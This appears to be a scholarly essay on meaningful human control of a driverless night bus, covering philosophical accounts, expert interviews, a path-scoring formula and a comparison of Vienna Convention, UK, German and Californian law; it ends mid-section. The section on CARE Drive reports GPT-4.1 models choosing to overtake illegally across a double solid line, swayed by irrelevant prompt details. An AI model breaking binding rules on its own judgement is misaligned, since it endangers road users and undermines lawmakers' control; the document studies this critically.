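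Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call meaningful human control necessary, though not sufficient, for a machine to be morally or socially good. The second bus gives a reason to doubt that control is necessary, since it would be odd to call a bus bad for refusing to abandon those passengers. Control seems valuable mainly as protection against mistakes. People would need some way to correct a bus that was wrong about what is right, but they would not need this protection from an infallible bus. A real version of the second bus would follow its maker's moral opinions, because engineers would have to decide what counts as right, and they would sometimes be wrong.

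The first bus has a similar problem, because somebody has to work out what a statute requires and turn that into software. Most real buses that follow the law would therefore resemble the third, with their maker interpreting the law for them. Parliament can still control such a bus if the maker revises its interpretation whenever the law changes and a regulator or court can correct a wrong one. Without those conditions, the maker has control, even if it happens to agree with parliament today.

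### How a new law reaches the bus

Calvert and colleagues distinguish two main ways a driving system can come to fit human reasons better. In "explicit distal updating", someone at a distance deliberately changes the system, for example by sending out new software or requiring drivers to take a course. In "implicit proximal updating", the driver or the software learns from events on the road, for example learning from a near miss to keep further from the car in front. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, counts designers, regulators and society among those who can exert control by explicit distal updating.

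A new law would reach the night bus by this deliberate route. It would pass from parliament through a regulator to the maker, which would then rewrite, test and install the software. Anyone along the way might delay or misunderstand the change, and the maker might resist it if it is expensive.

Calvert and colleagues examine three cases, none of which begins with a change in statute. The first compares Tesla's lock on video games with a recall by Mercedes-Benz. Mercedes-Benz found that some of its cars could show television and internet pages while moving, reported this to the American road safety regulator and changed the system. It acted on its own initiative, whereas public pressure reached Tesla through the regulator. Tesla's update shows how quickly the final step, changing the software, can happen. Neither example shows how long a legislature and a regulator would need to produce a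 new rule, or whether a company would obey one it disliked.

The second case concerns training. Calvert and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who had received only an operating manual took almost ten times as long as drivers trained for automated vehicles to give the road their full attention when required. The night bus has no driver, but the same problem could affect other people in the chain. If a new law changes what the bus does at level crossings, sending its director a revised manual may not be enough for her to understand the change.

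Their third case is software that continues to learn while it drives. They warn that such software can achieve its programmed objective and still produce a result far from what people want. Learning could also undo a deliberate update. Suppose the council lowers a speed limit, the maker updates the bus to follow it, and the bus then learns from surrounding traffic that driving slightly faster leads to fewer risky overtakes. After a few months it might have drifted back towards the old speed without anyone deciding it should. To keep lawmakers in control, the maker would have to block learned changes to anything the law fixes, or check regularly for them.

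### How quick and reliable the route must be

The Mars vehicle shows that control can survive a delay, but not how much delay is acceptable. For an ordinary law, a reasonable deadline is the date it takes effect. Human drivers have to comply from that day, and nobody says that parliament has lost control of them because they followed the old rules until then. If parliament passes a rule in spring that takes effect in autumn, the maker has the summer to update the software. But if the police close a bridge tonight, an update would come too late, so the bus has to respond at once to the barrier or a message.

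Reliability should depend on what is at stake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a service robot in healthcare should respond more closely to signs of distress than one in a shop. Similarly, the bus could display an old fare for a day after a change with little harm, but it should follow a new rule about stopping for schoolchildren from the first morning. Reliability matters even more when a whole fleet runs the same software, since one misreading would affect every bus, although one correction would also fix them all.

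The bus's behaviour must also stay the same when the law hasn't changed. If it slows down for a fake sign as well as for a new limit, or behaves differently each time the maker's lawyers change their minds, then lawmakers are only one influence among several. The regulator also needs the power to take the bus off the road if the maker goes bankrupt or refuses to install an update. Parliament could then at least stop the bus from driving by the old rule, even though it couldn't make it follow the new one.

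A regulator could investigate this by recording, over two or three years, the day each rule change along the route took effect and the day the bus changed its behaviour. It should also record changes in behaviour that no rule explains. Rules that cost the maker money would be especially informative, because a maker has its own reasons to adopt rules it likes. On a closed track, the regulator could add a harmless but pointless instruction, such as waiting ten seconds at an empty junction, and later withdraw it. A bus under the regulator's control should wait while the instruction is in force and stop waiting once it is withdrawn, whereas a bus that followed only sensible rules might ignore it.

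Judging how many late or mistaken updates are too many would require a standard as well as the records. Human bus drivers on the same route offer a fair one, since they also forget new limits and misread signs. If the bus adopted new rules at least as promptly and accurately as they did, including rules its maker opposed, it would be hard to deny that lawmakers controlled its driving as much as they control anyone's. If the updates arrived late mainly when they were expensive, the maker would be in control.

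## Whether laws and public values can settle particular cases

Even a bus that adopts every new law on the day it takes effect has to make many choices that the law leaves open. A speed limit of 50 km/h permits driving at 48 or 35. A duty to keep a safe distance doesn't specify whether the bus should stay ten metres behind the vehicle in front or fifteen. On an ordinary bus, the driver makes these choices. If public values also leave them open, a bus with no operator needs some other way to settle them, and the claim that tracking laws and public values can replace operator control applies to less of the bus's behaviour than it seems to.

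### Two rules for a bus behind a cyclist

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple procedure for turning their scale of reasons into behaviour. It has two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason unless it clashes with a more distal one, in which case set it aside.
2. Among the reasons that the first rule allows, respond to the most proximal.

They offer this procedure only as an example. It favours safety and social rules over individual freedom, and they note that a different procedure could give users more control by putting some proximal reasons first.

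Suppose the night bus comes up behind a cyclist riding at 20 km/h on a country road. The lane is too narrow for the bus to pass without crossing the solid centre line, which is illegal, and the opposite lane is empty.

Imagine first that the bus has a driver. Her most proximal reason is her intention to pull out and pass. Her plan to keep to the timetable is more distal, and the traffic law is more distal still. The rules have to be applied starting with the most distal reason. The law forbids crossing the line, so it overrides both the timetable and her intention to pull out. She also intends to ease off and stay 15 metres behind the cyclist. With the timetable overridden, nothing more distal conflicts with this intention, so by the second rule it determines what the bus does within the limits set by the law.

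Without the driver, the first rule still keeps the bus on its side of the line, but the second gives much less guidance. The most proximal reason left is the need to keep to the timetable, losing as little time as the law allows. That still leaves several lawful options. The bus could follow at 10 metres or at 30, or pull in at the next stop for two minutes to let the cyclist get well ahead. Public values bear on the choice, since most people would not want a cyclist to feel hounded by a bus at night, or passengers to sit waiting at an unlit stop. But these two values are at roughly the same distance from the action, and neither rule settles which should take priority.

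### What designers add

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's own account helps explain the difficulty. On their scale, distal reasons work only through more proximal ones, so a law against crossing the line cannot by itself move a bus. Something closer to the action has to set the bus's speed and position.

They answer that designers can build the responsiveness into the system. The scale allows this because a reason can be proximal in content even if someone formed it long before the machine acts on it. An engineer who sets the bus's following distance to ten metres has such a reason, and the bus acts on it every night.

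*CARE Drive*, the framework for testing whether AI models respond to reasons, includes a simulated car driving behind a cyclist. Its researchers had to choose the following distance. Dutch road safety advice is to stay two seconds behind, which they worked out as 7.3 metres. They rounded this up to ten "for safety and realism", so the last 2.7 metres came from them rather than from the advice.

The bus therefore does follow human reasons in such cases, but some of those reasons are the engineers'. This is compatible with the original theory of meaningful human control, which counts designers among the relevant people, but less so with the substitution claim that societal and regulatory reasons are enough. The transport authority could make the engineers' choices public decisions by approving them, although it could hardly examine every number in the software. If the software learned its following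 distance from recordings of human drivers, no engineer would have chosen that distance, and it would be hard to say whose reason it reflected.

Many of these choices don't matter. If nobody has a reason to prefer 14 metres to 15, there is nothing for the bus to track. The difficult cases are the ones where people have good reasons on both sides.

### When the reasons do not decide

Kozlovski argues that such cases are common. He calls them cases of reasons underdetermination, in which the reasons make neither option better, but do not make them equally good either. He starts from a view of rational choice on which a person should compare the options with everything relevant in mind, take the better one, and pick at random if they are exactly equal. Joseph Raz thought this view left something out. In his example, someone has to choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist.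 Perhaps neither is better, but nobody would seriously suggest that they have exactly the same value.

Philosophers often test whether two options are equal by improving one slightly. If following the cyclist and pulling in were exactly equal, shortening the wait at the stop by ten seconds would make pulling in the better choice. If the choice still seems open, the options were not equal. The choice may stay open partly because no common unit measures a cyclist's ease against a passenger's time. The lack of a unit makes close comparisons difficult but does not rule out every comparison, since forcing the cyclist off the road to save a minute would plainly be worse than waiting.

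Kozlovski concludes that none of three existing proposals solves the problem for tracking. Veluwenkamp would have machines track only the facts that favour an action, but those facts often do not settle which action to take. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would set moral limits on a machine's operation in advance. In Kozlovski's example, such limits might forbid a car to drive onto lawns except in an emergency. This leaves fewer reasons to consider, but they may still not settle the case.

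Kozlovski's objection to the third proposal, the scale of proximal and distal reasons, is less convincing. He reads the scale as giving each reason a score, which would require a common unit that may not exist. To show how absurd this could become, he imagines software that calculates the best response to a mutiny by precisely weighting every aspect of the case. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that proximity is meant to show where reasons stand relative to one another, not to be an absolute value. A reason's distance from an action is also different from its importance. Kozlovski's conclusion still holds, because ranking reasons by distance gives no answer when reasons at the same distance conflict, as they do in the cyclist example.

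He describes two ways of choosing when reasons don't settle the matter, though he leaves their use in this theory to future research. The first is to treat the problem as vagueness and arbitrarily select a more precise standard. A regulator could do this by ruling that a bus may follow a cyclist for at most a minute before it pulls in. The second comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On her view, someone facing such options can commit to one, and the commitment creates a new reason to choose it. A council might do something similar by resolving that its buses will put cyclists first, provided that a council can make such commitments.

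Either method would help the substitution claim, because it would give the bus a public reason to follow where it had none. Kozlovski also suggests that machines could detect such cases and refer them to a human. On the night bus, this would bring back an operator, who would have to decide cases often if they are as common as Kozlovski thinks.

### Explaining a choice that could have gone the other way

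Tracing also becomes harder. Kozlovski distinguishes three kinds of responsibility: being open to blame for an outcome, being able to explain or justify it, and having made a decision that reflects one's own values. Underdetermination causes the least trouble for blame, where it may be enough to show that the decision did not rest on a bad reason.

Kozlovski imagines a system that recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B. If the system cites only A's age, the doctor cannot justify the recommendation, because other factors favoured B and the reasons overall did not settle the choice. She would need to know what trade-offs the designers had built in. She might also lose ownership of the decision, because if she sees that several answers are reasonable, she may stop questioning the one the system gives.

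The night bus's service director would be in a similar position if the cyclist complained that the bus had sat behind him for four minutes. She could reply that this was lawful and safe, but pulling in would have been too. She could give a better answer if somebody had chosen between the two beforehand and recorded why. If the council had resolved in March that buses should not wait at unlit stops, she could tell him that, and he would have an explanation even if he disagreed with it.

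The bus can still meet the tracing condition when she lacks such an answer, because the original condition requires someone to understand the system, not to justify each of its movements. Kozlovski accepts that some systems may meet the condition even if no one closely understands the reasoning behind their outputs.

### Written rules and road customs

Customs can settle some of what written law leaves open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) say that an automated car should always obey the official rules and sometimes the unwritten ones, so customs can help to choose among lawful manoeuvres. If bus drivers in the area usually stay well behind cyclists at night, the night bus has a reason to stay 30 metres behind.

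Customs can also conflict with the law. For example, drivers on this road might routinely cross the line to pass cyclists when nothing is coming. The two-rule procedure does not clearly resolve this conflict, because law and custom are both distal reasons. The 2018 answer, however, puts the official rules first.

Not all specialists agree with that priority. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of the 35 automated-vehicle experts they had approached. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, and all but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The researchers first asked what a vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legal compliance, efficiency, comfort, fairness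 and local norms.

One expert wanted vehicles to adapt to local habits of giving way, which differ between countries. Another wanted them to obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore it, but thought a vehicle should depart from the posted speed limit to match the surrounding traffic if keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. The second expert seems to have cared mainly about danger and to have treated neither law nor custom as decisive.

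The experts then watched a video, based on a real incident, of an automated car behind a cyclist on a road where double yellow lines forbade crossing. The opposite lane was empty and the passenger had an important meeting. The researchers asked what would happen next and why, and some experts also volunteered what ought to happen. Only one, the group's sole specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several thought it should cross the line, arguing that waiting would hold up traffic, frustrate the people in the car and make the cyclist uneasy. Some experts thought staying behind the cyclist was safer, while others thought that a slow car disrupting traffic was itself a danger.

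This is some evidence that a widely shared value can support opposite actions in an ordinary situation. Five of the experts also expected a human driver to take control and overtake, so they resolved the case by relying on an operator, which is not possible on the night bus.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety should always come first and that obeying the law should be the default. They would allow carefully limited breaches when breaking the law would be safe and obeying it would frustrate values such as comfort or efficiency. If they are right, a bus cannot always follow both laws and public values, because public values sometimes favour breaking the law. But engineers and researchers are not the public, the sample included no legislators, and the questions about the video did not directly ask what the car should do.

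One expert pointed out that British law lets drivers overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. A legislature that foresees a conflict between the law and common sense can write such an exception into the rule, so that the vehicle does not have to choose between them. This exception would not help the night bus, though, because the cyclist ahead of it is travelling at about 12 mph.

### Giving each person's reasons a weight

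Another approach is to put numbers on the competing reasons. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, developed a formula that scores each path a vehicle might take. In their example, it comes to

*S* = *B* × (*w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + *w*₃*F*₃)

Each *F* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the path suits one person. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants enough room and no car close behind for long. Each *w* is the weight given to one person, and the weights add up to 1. *B* measures how balanced the weights are. It equals 1 when they match an ideal distribution, normally equal shares, and falls to 0 if anyone has no weight.

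The researchers simulated a car behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h, with no oncoming traffic. They compared staying behind with overtaking and leaving a small, medium or large gap beside the cyclist. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the policymaker enough extra weight made staying behind score highest, while giving it to the cyclist favoured overtaking with a large gap. At some weightings, a small change altered which option scored highest.

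These rankings depend heavily on how the researchers defined the scores. The policymaker's score falls gradually as the car leaves its lane, so a car one metre out of place still scores about 0.82. The score is also averaged over the whole path, so a brief illegal crossing lowers it only slightly. The researchers acknowledge that a police officer might see the crossing as simply illegal. No real policymakers, drivers or cyclists took part, and the formula cannot show which weights are right. It is useful because it makes the weights visible, so a regulator can see what trade-offs a manufacturer has made.

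If the driver's weight is set to zero because a vehicle has no operator, the balance factor *B* is also zero, every path scores zero, and the formula can't rank them. The researchers could avoid this by leaving the driver off the list and dividing the weight between the policymaker and the cyclist. But that would assume from the start that nobody needs to supply a driver's reasons, so the resulting scores could not support the claim that tracking laws and public values can replace operator control.

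### Telling a model the reasons

*CARE Drive* tests how a system's decisions change when it receives explicit reasons. The study used three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, all well behind today's models. Each model saw a simulated view of the road from behind a cyclist and read details such as speeds and distances. It then had to choose between staying behind the cyclist and overtaking across a double solid line.

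In some runs, the researchers told the model only that it was the decision-making part of an automated vehicle. In others, they also gave it the 13 kinds of reason from the expert interviews and told it that avoiding physical harm always came first. In some prompts, they also told it to reason step by step or to compare the two options in separate branches. They ran each version 30 times and counted how often the model overtook.

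| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, separate branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Every model obeyed the road markings in every run without the reasons, but the two larger models overtook in at least half of the runs with them. Adding the list clearly changed the decisions, but the models may not have weighed the reasons on it. The researchers always supplied the whole list, so they could not tell which reasons mattered, or whether the models just treated the list as permission to break a rule. Testing an equally long list of irrelevant considerations would have helped to separate these explanations. The paper describes a causal influence in its abstract, but only a systematic association between the stated reasons and the decisions in its discussion.

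In a second stage, the researchers added an oncoming vehicle and used GPT-4.1 with the separate-branches prompt. They varied five things: the time before a collision with the oncoming vehicle, whether another vehicle was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had been following the cyclist, and whether the model had to keep its explanation to a few sentences. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times.

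The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the results. With the shortest time to collision and none of the other pressures, the estimated chance of overtaking was about 12%. From that baseline, the longest time to collision raised the chance to 74%, and a vehicle behind raised it to 35%. A passenger in a hurry lowered it to 6%, although the researchers had expected an increase. The time spent following the cyclist had no clear effect. Limiting the explanation to a few sentences lowered the chance to 0.2%.

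Tracking would explain the response to the oncoming vehicle but not the effect of the explanation limit, because the length of an explanation is no reason for or against overtaking. Yet the limit changed the odds of overtaking more than anything in the traffic did. In an earlier check with unlimited explanations, the model overtook in 77% of runs on an empty road and in 93% of runs with a vehicle approaching. The approaching vehicle was 8.5 seconds away, so overtaking may have been safe, but its presence was hardly a reason to overtake more often. The researchers treated the 93% as agreement with the experts, but the experts had judged a scene with an empty opposite lane.

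They had also chosen this model and prompt partly because the combination agreed with the experts most often, so its measured responsiveness may be too high. Newer models might respond more consistently, which could be tested with the same method.

### What would support the substitution claim

Such experiments can show that a system's behaviour changes when a relevant consideration changes, which is the core of the tracking condition. They should also check that the behaviour stays the same when only something irrelevant changes, since GPT-4.1's behaviour changed in such a case. If legislators, experts and engineers would all want the same thing, the experiments cannot show whose reasons the system follows. They also do not test whether anyone meets the tracing condition.

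The research also leaves out the most important choice for the night bus, which is among several lawful manoeuvres. In the video, the simulation and the tests of language models, staying behind the cyclist was the only lawful option, so the research examined when a vehicle should break the law.

A more direct test would be to give several manufacturers the same public material, including the traffic code, official guidance, a record of local customs and the council's resolutions. Each manufacturer would independently write software for the night bus. Researchers would then test each version in a few hundred situations where more than one manoeuvre was lawful. The results would strongly support the substitution claim if the versions mostly behaved alike and all changed in the same way when the council changed a resolution. If they behaved alike but didn't change in this way, the evidence would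 be weaker, because the manufacturers might have trained their software on similar recordings of human drivers.

The researchers could show cyclists, passengers and other residents where the versions behaved differently. If none of them minded which version ran, the choice the law left open would be harmless. If cyclists strongly preferred one version and passengers another, the manufacturers would have been deciding a public question. The council would have to decide it instead before anyone could say that the public's reasons had replaced the driver's.

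## Who answers in law when a vehicle has no driver

Police can fine a bus driver who jumps a red light, but a driverless bus has nobody at the wheel, so legislators who allow driverless vehicles have had to decide who takes over the driver's legal duties. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, UK and German law, and California's rules all address this question. They can be compared on the standard the vehicle must meet, who answers for breaches, whether a human must be available, and the penalties.

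### The Vienna Convention

Article 8 of the convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. Under Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, the requirement to have a driver counts as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations and with domestic legislation on how such vehicles operate. The article has effect only in the country whose rules the system meets, so a bus approved in Germany does not automatically count as having a driver in France.

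Article 34 bis does not specify who must answer for the vehicle, require a human to be available, or set penalties. On its own, it comes closer than the other three regimes to accepting a vehicle because it complies with rules. But it leaves the operating rules to each country, which may use them to require both an answerable company and a human on call.

### The United Kingdom

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024, but most of it is not yet in force. The official text marks Part 1, which contains the regulatory scheme, as prospective. Carrilho reported on the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026 that full implementation still depends on detailed regulations and that the government is aiming for 2027.

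To be authorised under the Act, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring it in case they need to step in. It drives legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Ministers must also write safety principles. *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, quotes the principles' aim of a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are tired or drunk.

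Two bodies answer for a vehicle with nobody in charge on board. The law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* that every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for the way it drives. CMS, another law firm, says in its guide *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that this will usually be the manufacturer or developer. The second body is a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator". Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* says this operator, rather than the vehicle's user, has general responsibility for problems that arise on the journey. Even a person in the driver's seat who could take over generally commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself.

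The licensed operator must oversee the vehicle, but the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* doesn't specify what that involves. Section 12 lets ministers license operators and impose requirements on them, so future regulations will have to set out how many staff must be available and how quickly they must respond.

Ministers will be able to fine these bodies, order them to comply, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. CMS notes that ministers can issue some notices where a breach has caused road users loss, damage or "annoyance". A company will also commit a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

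### Germany

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow vehicles without drivers in approved operating areas. The vehicle must obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers and must have a system for avoiding accidents. If harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life first, and it may not choose between people based on personal characteristics such as age. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely.

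The law divides the driver's duties among three parties. The keeper, such as a bus company, runs the vehicle and must maintain it and ensure that someone carries out technical supervision. The manufacturer must document the system, assess its risks and train the people involved in running it. The technical supervisor must be a natural person, not a company.

The supervisor does not have to watch the journey continuously. The vehicle signals when it needs help, and the supervisor can then approve a manoeuvre or switch the driving system off. If the vehicle has come to a safe stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers at once. The vehicle checks any manoeuvre the supervisor approves, and must not carry it out if it would endanger people.

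The keeper is liable even if nobody was at fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident and €2 million for property damage, twice the ordinary limits. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor. Breaches of the operating rules can lead to fines, and the authorities can withdraw a vehicle's permit.

### California

The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, so the convention does not bind California. The state's current rules come from a 2024 statute, available in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), and from regulations that its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026.

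California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its system is designed to comply with the state's traffic code and local ordinances, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. The manufacturer must also certify that it will update the software by the date any change in those laws takes effect. A privately owned vehicle may not run in autonomous mode until it has the updates the manufacturer has released.

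The manufacturer needs a permit as well. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles of tests with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one. The manufacturer must also present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. The new rules also allow public bodies to run autonomous transit vehicles of up to 14,001 pounds (about 6.4 tonnes), so the transport authority could apply to run a small night bus in California.

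The manufacturer is the main party responsible in law. It holds the permit, must show that it can pay damages, and receives any notice from the police. The statute also defines an "operator" as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. Under this definition, an employee who starts the night bus and goes home could be its operator without directing or supervising anything.

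AB 1777 requires manufacturers to monitor each vehicle's status continuously and to keep a human reachable at all times through an emergency telephone line. A remote human operator who knows the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the vehicle or have it moved as an official directs. Emergency officials can also order vehicles out of an area, and the manufacturer has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet. These duties took effect on 1 July 2026.

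Penalties for bad driving are less direct for driverless cars than for human drivers. DeGeurin, in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (2026), describes the two as being in "two different legal realities". A police officer who sees a driverless car commit a violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must forward it to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer reports a danger and asks for priority review. The notice carries no set fine and creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe.

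The department can impose stronger sanctions through its power over the permit. It can cut a fleet's size, limit where or when the fleet runs, or require a test driver or support worker on board. It can also suspend or revoke the permit, immediately if there is an imminent hazard.

A new California law completed its final formal step on 30 September 2026 and will apply from 1 July 2028 (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). It will require manufacturers to send local technicians to crashes and other incidents, and to have enough communications capacity for all the remote sessions that may run at once. Cities and counties will be able to sue for civil penalties, but a violation will not be a crime. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports fines of up to $10,000 when a vehicle obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes. Moon (2026) also reports the 30-minute threshold in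 *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*.

### Whether any regime relies on rules alone

| | Who answers | Human within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | Left to each country | Left to each country |
| United Kingdom | Self-driving entity and licensed operator, usually companies | Operator must oversee; details await regulations |
| Germany | Keeper, manufacturer and technical supervisor | A supervisor who responds to the vehicle's signals |
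| California | Manufacturer | Remote staff who answer within 30 seconds |

All three domestic regimes require more than rule-following. The night bus would be illegal in Germany and California because nobody watches it from a control room or takes its calls. In Britain, a licensed operator would have to oversee it.

Much of the substitution claim still holds under these laws. Nobody has to approve the bus's ordinary turns and stops, and public rules set most of the standard for its driving. In California, the software must comply with a new law by the same date as human drivers. Germany's rule against choosing between people by age shows how a legislature can turn a public value into a design requirement instead of leaving the choice to engineers.

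The laws give less support to the demand for a human who decides at the time. A remote worker who answers within 30 seconds can't prevent a collision that develops in two seconds, but can move a car that is blocking a fire engine. This suggests that California's legislators were mainly concerned with situations that last long enough for a person to help, which fits the argument from unforeseen cases. However, the emergency line is for officials, and the rules add a separate link for passengers. A man banging on the door of the bus to escape an attacker is neither an official nor a passenger, so he might have to call the police and wait for them to reach the remote staff.

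In California, the department can require a person back on board as a remedy when something has gone wrong, and must lift that restriction once the manufacturer has dealt with the problem. Mecacci and colleagues likewise treat a driver as a fallback.

The view that somebody must be answerable matches the domestic laws best, because all three name a responsible party in advance. But on that view the party must be an identifiable person, and the law in Britain and California mostly names companies.

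### Who decides when a rule gets in the way

The three domestic laws differ most when obeying a rule would produce a poor result. Suppose the night bus meets the broken-down van again and can get past only by putting two wheels on the empty pavement.

In Germany, the bus would stop and propose the manoeuvre to the technical supervisor, who could approve it or leave the bus where it was. German law assigns a named person the decision that traffic law does not clearly settle. This is an operator's decision in the ordinary sense, though it may be the only thing the supervisor does all night.

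In California, the system must be designed to obey the vehicle code unless breaking it would make people safer. The vehicle could mount the pavement to avoid a lorry with failed brakes, but not to spare its passengers a delay. The software has to tell these cases apart itself, because there would be no time to call anyone. The exception therefore gives the manufacturer some of the judgement that a driver used to exercise, and the department can examine that judgement only beforehand, through the safety case, or afterwards.

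In Britain, the test allows an acceptably low risk of infractions. This makes sense for authorising a type of vehicle, but it doesn't settle whether the bus should pass the van. The self-driving entity would have to decide that in the design, unless the regulations leave the decision to the licensed operator's staff.

These differences affect the substitution claim. Lawmakers can write exceptions for the cases they foresee, but each legislature has left the other cases to someone else. Germany relies on a person who acts at the time, while California relies largely on a manufacturer that has acted in advance. The manufacturer's understanding of its own software therefore matters more in California.

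### Paying for harm and being responsible for it

Legal liability means that the law can make someone pay or otherwise bear the consequences when things go wrong. Moral responsibility, in the sense that matters for meaningful human control, also requires someone who meets the tracing condition.

A law can settle liability without any such person. Suppose the night bus hits a cyclist in fog in Germany, and the transport authority is the bus's legal keeper. The authority owes compensation even if it maintained the bus perfectly. Its insurer could pay within weeks even if nobody at the authority knew how the cameras performed in fog and the engineers who did know assumed that the authority had restricted the service. The tracing condition would still fail, and the payment would not provide the explanation that the family could demand on Kiener's account of answerability.

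Legislators have good reason to make a solvent party pay regardless of fault, because injured people need money soon and proving which of several hundred engineers made a mistake could take years. But this means a liability rule alone can't show that anyone controlled the vehicle.

People can also be morally responsible without being legally liable. If an engineer knew about the fog problem and kept quiet to protect a launch date, she would be partly to blame even if only her employer had to pay. Likewise, someone in the driver's seat who saw a child ahead and had time to brake may have done wrong by sitting still, even if the British immunity protects them from prosecution for the vehicle's driving.

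Vehicle law also cannot prove what control is. Legislators may require a human on call because the technology is new, because fire chiefs have complained, or because voters feel safer, and none of these reasons depends on a view about what control is. If California abolished its emergency line in 2035 because nobody used it, that would not refute the philosophers who think control needs a human presence. Article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention lets a requirement for a driver count as satisfied when there may be no human driver. A parliament could pass a similar clause under which every approved bus counted as being under human control, but we would learn nothing about the bus from that clause.

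Three legislatures with different legal traditions considered vehicles designed to obey traffic law, and all of them still wanted a responsible party and some human oversight. Their choices suggest that following rules is not yet enough to run a public service safely. They are weaker evidence that rule-following could never amount to control, because the legislatures had to plan for failures, whereas the night bus is assumed to be reliable.

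### Roles that give people the understanding they need

A defender of the legal approach can reply that tracing depends on what people know, which the law can change. The law can create a post, set qualifications that ensure its holder understands the vehicle, and forbid the vehicle to run while the post is empty.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes from a distance, from a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information or a new goal but does not drive it. Both must be trained and pass an assessment of their knowledge of the driving system. The manufacturer may assign them only the kinds of task it has certified them for, and must keep a list of who holds which certificate. Remote drivers also need a permit and a good driving record. The same requirements apply once vehicles enter commercial service.

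A 2022 German ordinance required technical supervisors to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification, as well as training from the manufacturer. Because the duties fall on a natural person, the supervisor also has reason to know that others may hold them responsible. The British Act instead makes each company nominate an individual who is responsible for the safety information the company gives the government.

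This is a good reply to the claim that legal duties can never produce moral responsibility. A trained supervisor who approves a manoeuvre onto the pavement knows what the bus will do and that the decision is hers, so she very probably meets the tracing condition for that manoeuvre.

She is less likely to meet it for the rest of the night. Her duties begin when the bus signals for help, and the most dangerous faults may be those the software doesn't detect. If the bus fails to detect a cyclist, it sends no signal, and she has not neglected any duty. The people who tested the cameras and those who decided to run the bus in fog are the ones who could have prevented that accident. California's remote assistants are in a similar position. They can stop one vehicle, but the rules give them no say in whether the manufacturer releases a software update.

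The safety case is more promising for faults of this kind, because somebody has to gather evidence about how the vehicle behaves before the vehicle can carry passengers. In California, whoever completes a plan or report for the permit must sign it under penalty of perjury, which gives that person a strong reason to find out whether it is true. Vehicles must also keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the manufacturer must preserve it for three years, so people can check afterwards what the system detected.

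But signing a report does not give the signatory power over the fleet, and the executive who has that power may have read only the two-page summary that the rules require. That would repeat the split between programmers who understand a weapon and commanders who answer for its use. A legislature could prevent this split by requiring the person who signs the safety case to pass an assessment on how the vehicle behaves and giving that person the authority to take the vehicle out of service.

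## What driverless taxis show about following public rules without a driver

Driverless taxis are the closest thing on public roads to the night bus. Waymo's cars carry passengers through several American cities with nobody at the wheel. They are only a partial test of the substitution claim. Passengers choose the destination, so each car carries out a private plan as well as following the law. Waymo runs its fleet for profit, whereas the bus serves a public authority. Waymo also has remote staff who can help a car in difficulty, which the bus lacks.

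### What remote staff do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. Nearly all replied that the staff advise the vehicle but do not drive it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the staff who support Aurora's driverless lorries to dispatchers who advise human drivers. If nobody answers a lorry's request, the lorry should still make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

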